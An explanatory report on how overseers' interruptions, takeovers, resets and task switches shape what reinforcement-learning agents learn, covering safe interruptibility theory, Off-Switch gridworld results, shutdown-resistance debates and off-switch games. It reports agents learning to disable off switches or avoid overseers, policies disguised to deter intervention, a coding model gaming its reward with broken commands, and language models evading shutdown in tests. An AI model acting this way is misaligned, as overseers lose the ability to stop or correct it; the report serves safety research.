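# How repeated environment switches during oversight affect what learning agents come to value

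## What is an environment switch, and what could it distort?

An environment switch occurs when a person overseeing a learning machine changes the surroundings it acts in or learns from. A warehouse robot that learns on the job may go through dozens of switches a day. An operator stops it when it rolls towards a ramp, steers it by remote control and then hands control back. Between shifts, it practises in a simulated warehouse. Its owners move it to a different job, and someone puts the boxes back after each failed attempt. If the robot keeps updating itself throughout, these events become part of its training, even if nobody intended them to. They may change what the robot does, what it predicts and what it pursues, and many short switches may have a different effect from a few long ones.

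Robots of this kind already work in laboratories. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that was taught four tasks, including folding a towel and fitting a screwdriver bit into its holder, while a person stood by to take over through virtual-reality controls. In the 41 attempts kept for the screwdriver task, which totalled 21.6 minutes of motion, the person was in control for just under 4% of the time. A new attempt began about every 32 seconds. The system made one learning update for every five steps of robot control, or about 190 updates between restarts. The switching rate is the number of switches per unit of learning, measured in updates, and a phase is the stretch between two switches.

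Gu and colleagues did not test whether a different training schedule would have changed the outcome. As of December 2026, no experiment seems to have varied only how often overseers switch an agent's environment and then measured the agent's goals, so the answer has to come from related results, each of which covers part of the question.

### How such an agent learns

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. The agent is the system that learns. The environment is whatever supplies its observations and rewards, which may be the real world, a simulation or a task. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (for a robot, where it stands and what it holds), picks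 an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go better by the designers' measure. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions.

Most agents have to weigh later rewards against immediate ones, and they usually do it by discounting. A number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward according to how far off it lies, so that the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

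$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

An agent with discount factor γ in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is ten steps when γ is 0.9 and a hundred when γ is 0.99. An interruption that lowers reward only far beyond that horizon hardly affects what the agent learns. The value function, which is unrelated to values in the everyday sense, is the agent's estimate of the discounted sum of future rewards from a given state, or for a given action in that state.

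*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives a small example. A robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. If each job is a single choice and we ignore discounting, a trip is worth 1 without the interruptions and an average of 0.5 with them. Sorting then looks better, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers still want it to fetch the boxes.

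What the robot has stored depends on its design. A model-based agent learns to predict what each action leads to and what reward follows, and it plans with those predictions. It stores "going outside ends in a shutdown half the time" separately from "a fetched box earns 1". If the prediction about shutdowns is corrected, it immediately plans trips again. A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly, without those predictions. One that learns values stores only the value 0.5 for "go outside", with no record of whether rain, the operator or a poor reward for boxes produced it. It can raise that value only by making more trips, which it has learned to avoid.

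### Four kinds of switch

Overseers can change an agent's environment in four main ways. The effect of each depends largely on whether the agent keeps learning during the switch. If the agent isn't updated on anything that happens during a switch, it ends with the same policy and beliefs it started with.

Stopping an agent and taking over its actions are both interruptions, but a robot may learn a great deal during a takeover, whereas it learns nothing with its power off. The system that Gu and colleagues built learns by imitation, without any reward. It balances human and robot movements in the new training data so that the rarer human ones still influence what it learns. If balance means equal shares, the person was in control 4% of the time but supplied about 40% of the samples the system trained on. An earlier paper, *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), also treated whatever the robot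 was doing just before a takeover as low-quality, on the assumption that the person saw a failure coming. Interventions can also be used in reward-based learning, as in *Learning while Deploying* (2026), where a fleet of 16 two-armed robots improved a single shared policy.

The usual reason to move an agent into a simulation is to train it, because practice there is cheap and breaks nothing. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (Xing, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a drone's real flights to model how it moves under different conditions. The policy is trained in a simulation based on that model and then flies the drone in changing wind, where it recovers from a recurring disturbance in about a second. Overseers can also use a simulation only to test the agent, with updates turned off so that the test doesn't change it.

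Changing the task or the reward is another kind of switch. A new reward affects only an agent that is still learning, because a frozen policy doesn't use the reward. An agent that takes written instructions, however, can switch tasks without any update. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that many deployed agents should keep learning, partly because their goals change. They note that people often impose these changes, for instance when a company's priorities shift or a regulator adds a rule.

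A reset returns the environment to a starting point but keeps what the agent has learned. Much training runs in episodes that begin from a starting state and end after some number of steps. The agent seldom learns during a reset, but resets shape what it learns before and after them. Rewards that would have come after the end of an episode never count, and situations far from the starting point rarely come up. Behdin and colleagues note that overseers can rarely reset the world in deployment.

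Overseers can't make every switch harmless by discarding the data from it, because what an agent never sees also shapes what it learns. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Composer, a coding model that Cursor retrains on its users' reactions. The developers had discarded every example in which the model sent an invalid command to its software tools. Composer then learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never reduced its reward. The developers fixed this by counting the broken commands as failures. This case involved no switch by an overseer, but deleting interruptions could have the same effect. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted stretches from a robot's history is also likely to introduce bias. Gu and colleagues, whose system discards every failed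 or aborted attempt, name selection bias as a limitation. So a switch without learning cannot distort anything by itself, but it can still do so through the data the agent learns from afterwards.

### Policy, beliefs and learned goal

Suppose the robot that people carry indoors when it rains now sorts boxes all day, even in dry weather. Anyone who watches it can see that its policy has changed.

Beliefs are harder to observe. Suppose staff restore the shelves every time the robot drops a box. A model-based agent may then learn to predict that dropped boxes return to the shelf on their own. Its goals are unchanged, and it may behave much as before until the staff leave and it keeps handling boxes carelessly.

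The learned goal is what the agent's choices consistently favour, including in situations it never trained on. The rain-trained robot could be tested in a new building with a covered yard and no operator. If it keeps giving up trips after plenty of evidence that they are worthwhile, and takes detours to get back under the main roof, then it has come to pursue being indoors. A single refusal to go out would prove little, since an outdated value estimate produces the same behaviour for a while. This ambiguity makes learned goals the hardest of the three to measure.

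People easily confuse reward, value function and learned goal. In the rain example, a fetched box always earns a reward of 1, but the value of a trip falls from 1 to 0.5, which is accurate given how often trips end in a shutdown. We can't tell from either number what the robot has come to pursue. Behdin and colleagues adopt the "reward hypothesis", which holds that the reward function expresses an agent's goals and purposes. This describes what designers ask for, but not fully what training produces, because quite different aims can earn the same reward. For example, a robot that pursues boxes on shelves and one that pursues an empty yard would score alike until a lorry took the boxes away.

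The reward can also differ from what the designers intended. Composer at one point learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its reward never penalised code it had not written. Its developers wanted it to ask about ambiguous requests, but not to stop editing, so they changed the reward.

### The uninterrupted twin

Any claim that switches changed an agent needs a comparison, most naturally with an uninterrupted twin that has the same starting point, learning algorithm and amount of learning, but no switches. Distortion is the difference between the two in goals, policy or beliefs.

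An interrupted agent and its uninterrupted twin have to face the same test situations. Otherwise, a robot standing indoors and a robot standing in the yard will act differently just because of where they are. Orseau and Armstrong address this in their definition of safe interruptibility, the property that interruptions do not, in the long run, change the policy an agent learns for acting without them. At each point in the interrupted agent's own history, they compare the reward its policy would earn from there with no further interruptions to the reward the best possible policy would earn from the same point. The best possible policy is convenient in proofs, but experimenters seldom know it and have to train a twin instead.

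Robot studies do not always include a control that isolates the effect of human takeovers. Gu and colleagues compared their system, which learned during the work, with a version that kept its policy fixed during the work and trained afterwards for the same number of updates. People took over in the same way in both versions, so the comparison tests the timing of updates but not the effect of takeovers. In 20 attempts at each task, the version that learned during the work completed at most two more than the other. Another comparison replaced the data collected during the work with extra human demonstrations, which removed the takeovers but also changed what the robot learned from.

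Whether an agent differs from its twin is a separate question from whether it has the goal its designers wanted. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward function, so a twin that learns well enough ends up behaving as intended, and any lasting departure from it is a fault. Without that assumption, the twin may behave badly, and an agent with no distortion may share its bad goal. A switch can then move an agent towards the intended goal, and overseers often rely on switches to do this. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a person took the controls in order to change the policy, and after training the robot completed more of its tasks than before. If the takeovers contributed to that, they improved the policy even though they distorted it in the sense used here.

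### Forgetting, and which agents go on learning

A neural network typically stores what it learns about different tasks in the same adjustable weights, so an update made for one task can alter behaviour in another. This effect, called interference, can help or harm. Forgetting is the harmful case in which performance on an earlier task falls after training on later ones. Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025), in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, attribute forgetting to a trade-off: a network loses old skills if its weights change freely, but protecting the weights limits what it can newly learn. Plasticity, a trained network's ability to keep learning, can also decline over a long run of training. An overseer who moves an agent back and forth between two environments may therefore change the agent even if the switches themselves don't reduce its reward.

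All of this concerns agents that are still learning, and most deployed agents are not. Behdin and colleagues call the usual practice "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain when performance has dropped too far. A continual learner never settles on a final policy, so an agent whose learning steps shrink to zero is not one, however long it trained.

Language-model agents are harder to classify. Most providers train on fixed datasets and release a new model every few months. Cursor's Composer comes much closer to continual learning. In March 2026, Cursor could release a version retrained on user reactions as often as every five hours, after checking it against a set of tests. A model with fixed weights may still carry information forward in notes it saves and rereads, or in the text of a long session. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When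 Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning in language models as a problem of managing this context. Behdin and colleagues accept that context can in principle act as a learning rule, but they leave open whether a limited window of text allows enough exploration, or lets an agent work out which past actions earned a reward.

An oversight switch can have a lasting effect on an agent only if something persists after it, such as changes to the agent's weights or notes. An agent that starts every session afresh from the same weights therefore cannot carry that effect into the next session, unless its developers later train on the records.

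## When does being interrupted change what an agent learns?

Some learning agents end up with the same policy however often people interrupt them. Others learn to avoid the places where interruptions happen, or to disable the stop button. The difference can depend on just one term in the learning rule and on how the agent's software records the moments when a person was in control.

### Interruption as an imposed policy

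When the operator carries the warehouse robot in from the rain, the robot's data show only that going outside sometimes ends indoors with no reward, so the intervention looks like part of the environment. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by having the overseer change the robot's behaviour rather than its surroundings. A different policy temporarily picks the robot's actions. The data then show that the robot went out, turned round and drove home, as if it had chosen to, and that the environment responded to each action as usual.

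Their model has three parts. An initiation function *I* gives the chance that an interruption should start in a given situation. It might be 1 at the edge of a ramp, or after a signal from the operator's remote control, and 0 elsewhere. An interruption policy, written π^INT, picks the actions during the interruption, such as stopping or backing away. A number θ (theta) between 0 and 1 limits how reliably interruptions take effect. If the agent's own policy is π, the policy it actually follows in state *s* at step *t* is

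$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t\, I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta_t\, I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of picking action *a* in state *s*. With *I* = 1 and θ = 0.9, the interruption policy takes control nine times in ten. θ does not measure how often people press the button. It is the probability that a press works, and it belongs to the agent's software.

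Safe interruptibility compares the agent's own policy π, which it learns while following this mixture, with the best possible policy. Let *V^π*(*h_t*) and *V\**(*h_t*) be the discounted rewards that the two would collect, without further interruptions, after the interrupted agent's history *h_t* up to step *t*. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some schedule of θ that rises to 1 gives

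$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^{*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\bigr]=0$$

A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero, which permits occasional exploratory mistakes. Both versions allow interruptions to bias the agent, as long as the bias eventually fades. Neither sets a deadline, so an agent could meet the definition and still behave badly for a robot's whole working life.

### Why an agent might stay away from its overseers

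An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives, including during interruptions, can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action *a* earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action *b* earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1. In state 2, action *a* would also earn 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take *b*, which earns nothing there.

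Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take *a*, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Now suppose that interruptions take effect in state 2 with probability θ. Even if we charge the agent only for the first possible interruption, always trying to take *a* is worth at most

$$1 + 0.5\,(1-\theta) + 0.5 = 2 - 0.5\,\theta$$

which is 1.75 when θ is 0.5. Staying in state 1 and taking *b* forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The agent therefore stays in state 1, and nobody interrupts it again. If we count no further interruptions, as the definition requires, its policy is worth 0.2 less than the best one at every step, and the gap never closes.

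The rate of interruption also matters. The bound 2 − 0.5θ falls below 1.8 once θ passes 0.4, so the agent's behaviour changes at or before that point. Until it changes, interruptions only reduce the agent's reward, but afterwards the agent avoids state 2 altogether. An overseer who only counted interruptions would see them drop to zero and might mistake that for good behaviour.

### Why the button must sometimes fail

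An agent can't find out which action is best unless it keeps trying all of them. If an operator stops a robot every time it reaches a ramp, the robot never learns what lies beyond. Orseau and Armstrong keep θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, below 1 so that the agent can sometimes continue. They also let θ approach 1 over time, because overseers want interruptions to work reliably.

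How fast θ may rise depends on how the agent explores. A common method, called ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε (epsilon) and the best-known action otherwise. For the agent to settle on the best policy, ε has to shrink towards zero. Suppose the operator presses the button at every visit to a state with *m* possible actions. The agent then tries an action that neither the operator nor the current policy favours only when it explores and the interruption fails, which happens with probability 1 − θ. The probability of trying that particular action is therefore ε(1 − θ)/*m*. One permitted schedule sets ε = 1/√*n* and θ = 1 − 1/√*n* after *n* visits, which makes this probability 1/(*mn*). The sum of 1/*n* over all visits grows without limit, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. If θ rose as fast as 1 − 1/*n* with the same ε, the sum would be finite and the guarantee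 would be lost.

An action tried infinitely often may still be tried very rarely. With four actions, the schedule gives a neglected action two or three trials in the first 10,000 visits, by which point the button works 99% of the time. Under another permitted schedule, θ = 1 − 1/log *t*, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. Reducing that to 1% would take more than 10^43 steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

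A button designed to fail some of the time conflicts somewhat with the definition of interruptibility in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which is operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the mechanism. The conflict is limited because θ guards against an operator who presses the button at every opportunity. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved a version of the result without θ for Q-learning, a standard algorithm. Their version requires only that the agent carry out every action in every state infinitely often. If operators don't interrupt the agent on enough of its visits to each state, the button can work every time they press it.

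### The term that lets interruptions in

Q-learning and another standard algorithm, Sarsa, both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), the estimated discounted reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move one entry a fraction α (alpha) of the way towards a new estimate:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s_t,a_t) &\leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\bigl[r_t+\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\bigr]\\
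\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s_t,a_t) &\leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\bigl[r_t+\gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

Q-learning and Sarsa differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the highest value available in the next state, whatever the agent does there. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next. If a person has taken over by then, the person chooses that action, and its low value reduces the value Sarsa learns for the action that led there.

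Suppose entering a corridor earns a robot no immediate reward, and its value table holds 10 for driving on through the corridor and 0 for standing still. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning assigns entering the corridor a value of 9, however often people stop the robot inside. Sarsa moves its estimate toward 9 when the robot drives on and toward 0 when someone stops it, so the estimate settles around 4.5 if people stop the robot half the time. If a detour is worth 6, the Sarsa robot switches to it once people stop the robot more than a third of the time, while the Q-learning robot keeps using the corridor.

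Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, under conditions discussed below, and that Sarsa is not. They also found a simple repair for Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa. When updating the table, Safe Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the action that was carried out. For example, if an operator makes a robot stand still, the update still uses the value of what the robot would have done.

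All this works only if the software credits each result to the right action. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, encountered this problem when they tested neural-network agents in Off-Switch, a small grid on which an agent walks to a goal. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route passes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. A button on a longer route disables the interruption. An agent that is stopped scores about −100, so taking the detour to press the button gives a much higher expected score, but the designers want the agent not to press it.

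A2C, which adjusts its policy using the rewards its actual behaviour earns, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, but this result depended on a small change to its code. When an interruption replaced the agent's move "left" with "up", the update had to record "up" as the action taken. Otherwise the agent would have learned that choosing "left" doesn't move it left, and it would again have treated the interruption as part of its environment.

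Leike and colleagues also switched off multi-step returns, a feature of Rainbow that adds up several real rewards before using the value estimates. Those rewards depend on what the agent did, including any actions imposed on it. In a different grid, where the agent's own moves could become unreliable, Rainbow with three-step returns quickly learned to avoid the cause. An engineer who turns this feature on to speed up learning could therefore unintentionally make an agent sensitive to interruptions, although Leike and colleagues did not report testing this in Off-Switch.

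### The objective matters more than the type of algorithm

Leike and colleagues explained their results with the standard distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa, learns about the behaviour it is following, whereas an off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn about the best policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt showed that this distinction does not predict how an agent responds to interruptions.

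A modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to the usual description of a reinforcement-learning problem, *P_A*(*a* | π, *s*), which gives the probability that action *a* is carried out in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions are a special case. The function can also describe a worn motor, a ban on certain actions, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent proceed.

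In an ordinary problem, several ways of defining the best policy give the same answer. When something can modify the agent's actions, they come apart:

- **Bellman optimality**, the objective behind Q-learning, values an action as if the agent will be free to take the best action at every later step.
- **Virtual policy value** assumes that the agent's own policy will pick the later actions. Virtual Sarsa, which is in effect Safe Sarsa, learns this.
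- **Empirical policy value** uses the later actions that are really carried out, as ordinary Sarsa does. Langlois and Everitt call this version Empirical Sarsa.
- **Reward maximisation** looks only at the total reward each policy brings in. Evolution strategies, which try out many variants of a policy and keep what scores well, work this way.

Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are all on-policy, yet Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning. The effect of interruption depends on whether the modified actions enter the calculation.

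Agents that account for modifications can respond in two ways. They can steer towards states where overseers have less control, for instance by disabling an off switch. They can also change the policy so that the overseer has less reason to step in, for instance by making it look easier to understand than it is. Empirical Sarsa has an incentive only for the first, because it ignores any modification of the action it is about to take. Reward maximisation creates an incentive for both. Langlois and Everitt also tested the algorithms under a supervisor who checks the policy in a simulation, and the objective again determined how each one responded.

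When interventions depend on the agent's policy, there may also be no policy for empirical Sarsa to settle on. Langlois and Everitt construct a case with three actions in which, whatever policy the agent adopts, its value estimates favour a different one.

### Ignoring interruptions means ignoring damage

Langlois and Everitt trained the four algorithms in Off-Switch and in Whisky-Gold, another of Leike and colleagues' grids. In Whisky-Gold, a flask on the way to the goal gives a small reward, but an agent that drinks from it then makes mostly random moves and struggles to reach the much larger reward at the goal. The flask represents anything that damages the agent's ability to carry out its decisions. To make the task easier to learn, Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid and biased the random moves away from the goal. They ran each algorithm 15 times in each environment.

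| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved as intended in both environments. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa leave the off switch alone but drink the whisky, in both cases because they value the future as if their own choices will be carried out. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies take account of the random moves, and so also of the interruptions. Virtual Sarsa's result in Off-Switch was less stable than the table suggests, because individual runs moved back and forth between strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used there.

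Designers can sometimes avoid the trade-off by choosing which action the software records. If it records the move the agent chose, rather than the random one it made, Q-learning treats the stagger as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. A designer could record the chosen action when the robot's hardware fails and the executed action when a person takes over, but the software would need a way to tell which had happened. The method also requires that the modification depend only on what the policy does in the current state, which rules out a supervisor who inspects how the agent would behave elsewhere.

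### Several learners at once

An agent can also learn from interruptions to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both are rewarded for speed and penalized slightly for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when the car behind is very close, because he fears a collision. Bob, who owns the rear car, never takes over. His car learns that following closely deters Adam from braking, even though Adam still can, and that the extra speed is worth the penalty.

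Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not solve this. The algorithm keeps a car's own interruptions from distorting what it learns, but Bob's car encounters Adam's braking as part of the traffic. The original definition also fails here, because one agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and agents that keep adapting to each other may never settle on fixed policies.

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic* safe interruptibility in terms of a single update. Given the agents' current value tables, the state and the action, θ must not affect the probability of any possible new table. The agents must also be able to explore everything infinitely often while θ rises to 1.

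Agents meet this definition if they see everyone's actions, keep a value for every combination of those actions, and use an update like Q-learning's. Interruptions change which combination occurs but not what follows from it. The drawback is that the table of values can be very large, since ten agents with four actions each have more than a million combinations in every state.

When agents record only their own actions, interrupting one can change what another learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each pick 0 or 1 and both earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to pick 0 and the second to pick 1. If the second agent already prefers 1, the first is rewarded for picking 0 only when the second explores, picks 0, and is not interrupted. This happens with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ), where ε is the exploration rate and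 θ is the probability of interruption, so what the first agent learns about its own action depends on how often people override its partner. The researchers propose telling every agent when any of them has been interrupted and leaving those steps out of the learning data. They prove that this is safe under their model of interruptions.

Even then, an interrupted group may not learn the same behaviour as an uninterrupted one. Interruptions still affect which situations come up most often, and so which values the agents update most. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that when a group could settle into several different stable patterns, this can push it towards one of them. In the matching game, for example, both agents picking 0 and both picking 1 are equally good, and a history of interruptions could affect which one they settle on even though no single update was biased.

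### How hard is it to keep an agent stoppable?

These results have become part of a wider argument about whether advanced AI systems would resist being shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, counts Orseau and Armstrong's paper among the formal results that people use to argue that shutdown is not especially hard to secure. Thorstad disputes the claim that shutdown is hard to secure when an agent's actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, contending that the existing arguments for it need substantial extra assumptions.

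One disagreement is about how a shutdown request affects an agent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if it keeps running will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that a shutdown request is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and that an agent that gives weight to human wishes would not be indifferent to defying one. Thorstad's agent complies because of what it infers from the request, whereas the Q-learning agent leaves the button alone because interruptions don't affect its values.

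Researchers also disagree about how agents behave in situations that never came up in training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have modelled an agent that is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. In a new situation with many ways to keep running and only one way to shut down, most of those reward functions favour continuing to run. Thorstad objects that today's systems generalise from similar cases rather than treating every unfamiliar situation as unrelated to their training. The proofs for Q-learning can't settle this, because they apply only to an agent that visits every state and never has to generalise.

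Experiments have not settled the question either. Thorstad discusses a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models, since superseded, were solving mathematics problems when they learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. These experiments tested how models respond to a shutdown, not whether past interruptions had trained them to resist one.

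Thorstad also objects that some remedies make agents perform worse. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer episodes, so that they would gain nothing by delaying a shutdown. In Thorstad's example, such an agent chooses at random between an episode of two steps and one of five, even if it could collect far more in the longer one. A Q-learning agent makes a similar sacrifice in Off-Switch, where it accepts a 50% chance of never reaching the goal. Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how likely agents are to resist interruption otherwise.

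### Where the theorems stop applying

The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible assumes a finite number of states, each with its own entries in a table. What the agent learns while an operator steers it home then changes only the values for the states it passes through. A neural network does not store each state's values separately, so the same learning can also change its values for other states. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into. They suggest training more often on data from agents that have not been interrupted for a long time, but they did not test this. Orseau and Armstrong have a theorem that covers infinitely many states, but it concerns an idealised agent that no computer could run, in deterministic environments.

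Endless exploration is just as unrealistic. A robot that drives off a loading dock may not get another try, and any real agent learns from a limited amount of data. If interruptions have kept it away from part of the warehouse, its values there may be wrong, even under Q-learning. The theorem guarantees that such errors disappear eventually, but it doesn't limit how large they can be after a month of work.

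The proof also assumes that the world stays the same and that the learning rate α shrinks towards zero, slowly enough for the agent to correct its early mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to interrupt agents that constantly adapt to a changing environment, but an agent whose learning steps shrink to zero eventually stops adapting. If α stays fixed so that the agent can keep up with change, recent experience keeps shifting its values and they never fully settle. The unstable runs of Virtual Sarsa in Off-Switch show that this can matter a lot even on a small grid.

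The proof also doesn't cover policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that led to high reward. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models, and they include A2C, which disabled the off switch. Langlois and Everitt tested a simple policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on a choice between three options worth 1, 0 and −1, where the option carried out tended to be one the policy was unlikely to select. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always selected the best option and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to select mostly the worst option and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its selections almost evenly between the best and middle options and averaged −0.54. It neither ignored the modification nor made use of it, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to later work.

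An interruption can disrupt the later behaviour of an agent with a memory, even when its weights are fixed. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone whose policy keeps a running summary of what it has observed, because its sensors never show all the surrounding traffic. When a pilot or a safety system takes over, the summary continues to update during manoeuvres that the policy did not choose. Collisions were more likely after control returned to the policy. The best of three redesigned policies, which took account of the interruption when updating the summary, had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard one. A policy that was still learning would also train on these riskier flights.

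The theorems also don't distinguish many short interruptions from a few long ones. In the finite-state version, the agent's software randomly decides at every step whether to interrupt, with a probability that depends only on the current state and θ. This determines how often interruptions occur, but the length of a phase has no separate effect. Regular interruptions raise another difficulty, which Orseau and Armstrong illustrate with a robot that is interrupted for an hour every night at 2 a.m. Its designers would not want it to resist, but they would want it to finish or secure its work beforehand, so it has to learn when the interruption is coming. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may require a completely different solution.

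## Should an agent learn anything from an interruption?

Researchers who work on safe interruptibility think an agent should learn nothing from an interruption, because the interruption is not part of the agent's task and does not change it. Other researchers point out that people usually have a reason for stopping a machine. They argue that a robot that ignores the reason will repeat its mistake, and someone will have to stop it again.

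### What a press of the button reveals

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to serve a person but is unsure what she wants. The robot is considering an action worth an unknown amount *U* to her. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6, and the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 5, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot therefore gains 3 by leaving its off switch alone. In general, if π(*U*) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, the gain from waiting is

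$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative when the person always decides correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. But if the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 5 − 8*e*, and the robot does better to act without asking once *e* exceeds 3/8. Sometimes we would want the robot to do this. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

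The game has a single decision, but the agents in this report face many interruptions. If each press teaches the robot more about what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to leave the switch alone. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference, the subject of Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). This does little harm if the robot has learned correctly what people want, but an off switch is mainly useful when it hasn't.

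How much should a robot infer from one press? Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat the press as a choice between two futures. In one, the robot completes its planned path ξ_R. In the other, ξ_off, it follows the path up to the moment of the press and then stays where it is. If *r* is a candidate for the reward function the person has in mind, and β measures how reliably she picks the better future, then

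$$P(\text{off}\mid r)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{\text{off}}))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{\text{off}}))+\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_R))}$$

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug, and it considers crossing equally likely to be 2 points better or 2 points worse than stopping. With β = 1, the person would press the button 12% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. One press therefore raises the robot's confidence that she wants it off the rug to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%.

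The second press should count that much only if it is separate evidence about the rug. If an operator stopped the robot there twice a day because of the shift schedule, the robot would soon conclude that the rug was very valuable. Under this rule, the frequency of interruptions can directly change the agent's goal, even if they have nothing to do with its behaviour. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

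### Using interruptions as the reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses no task reward. The agent receives −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step. The person may then steer for a while but need not steer well, since noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it. For example, a driver who brakes just before a collision demonstrates poor driving, but the timing still shows that the car had already gone wrong.

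The method relies on people intervening more often when the agent is doing badly. Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation by comparing two automated overseers. One intervened, with high probability, when it judged the agent's action clearly worse than its own. The other intervened at random. The scores below are averages over overseers of three skill levels, where 100 is a reference expert's score.

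| Task | Interventions timed to mistakes | Random interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robotic hand | 78 | 35 |
| Walking on two legs | 104 | 67 |
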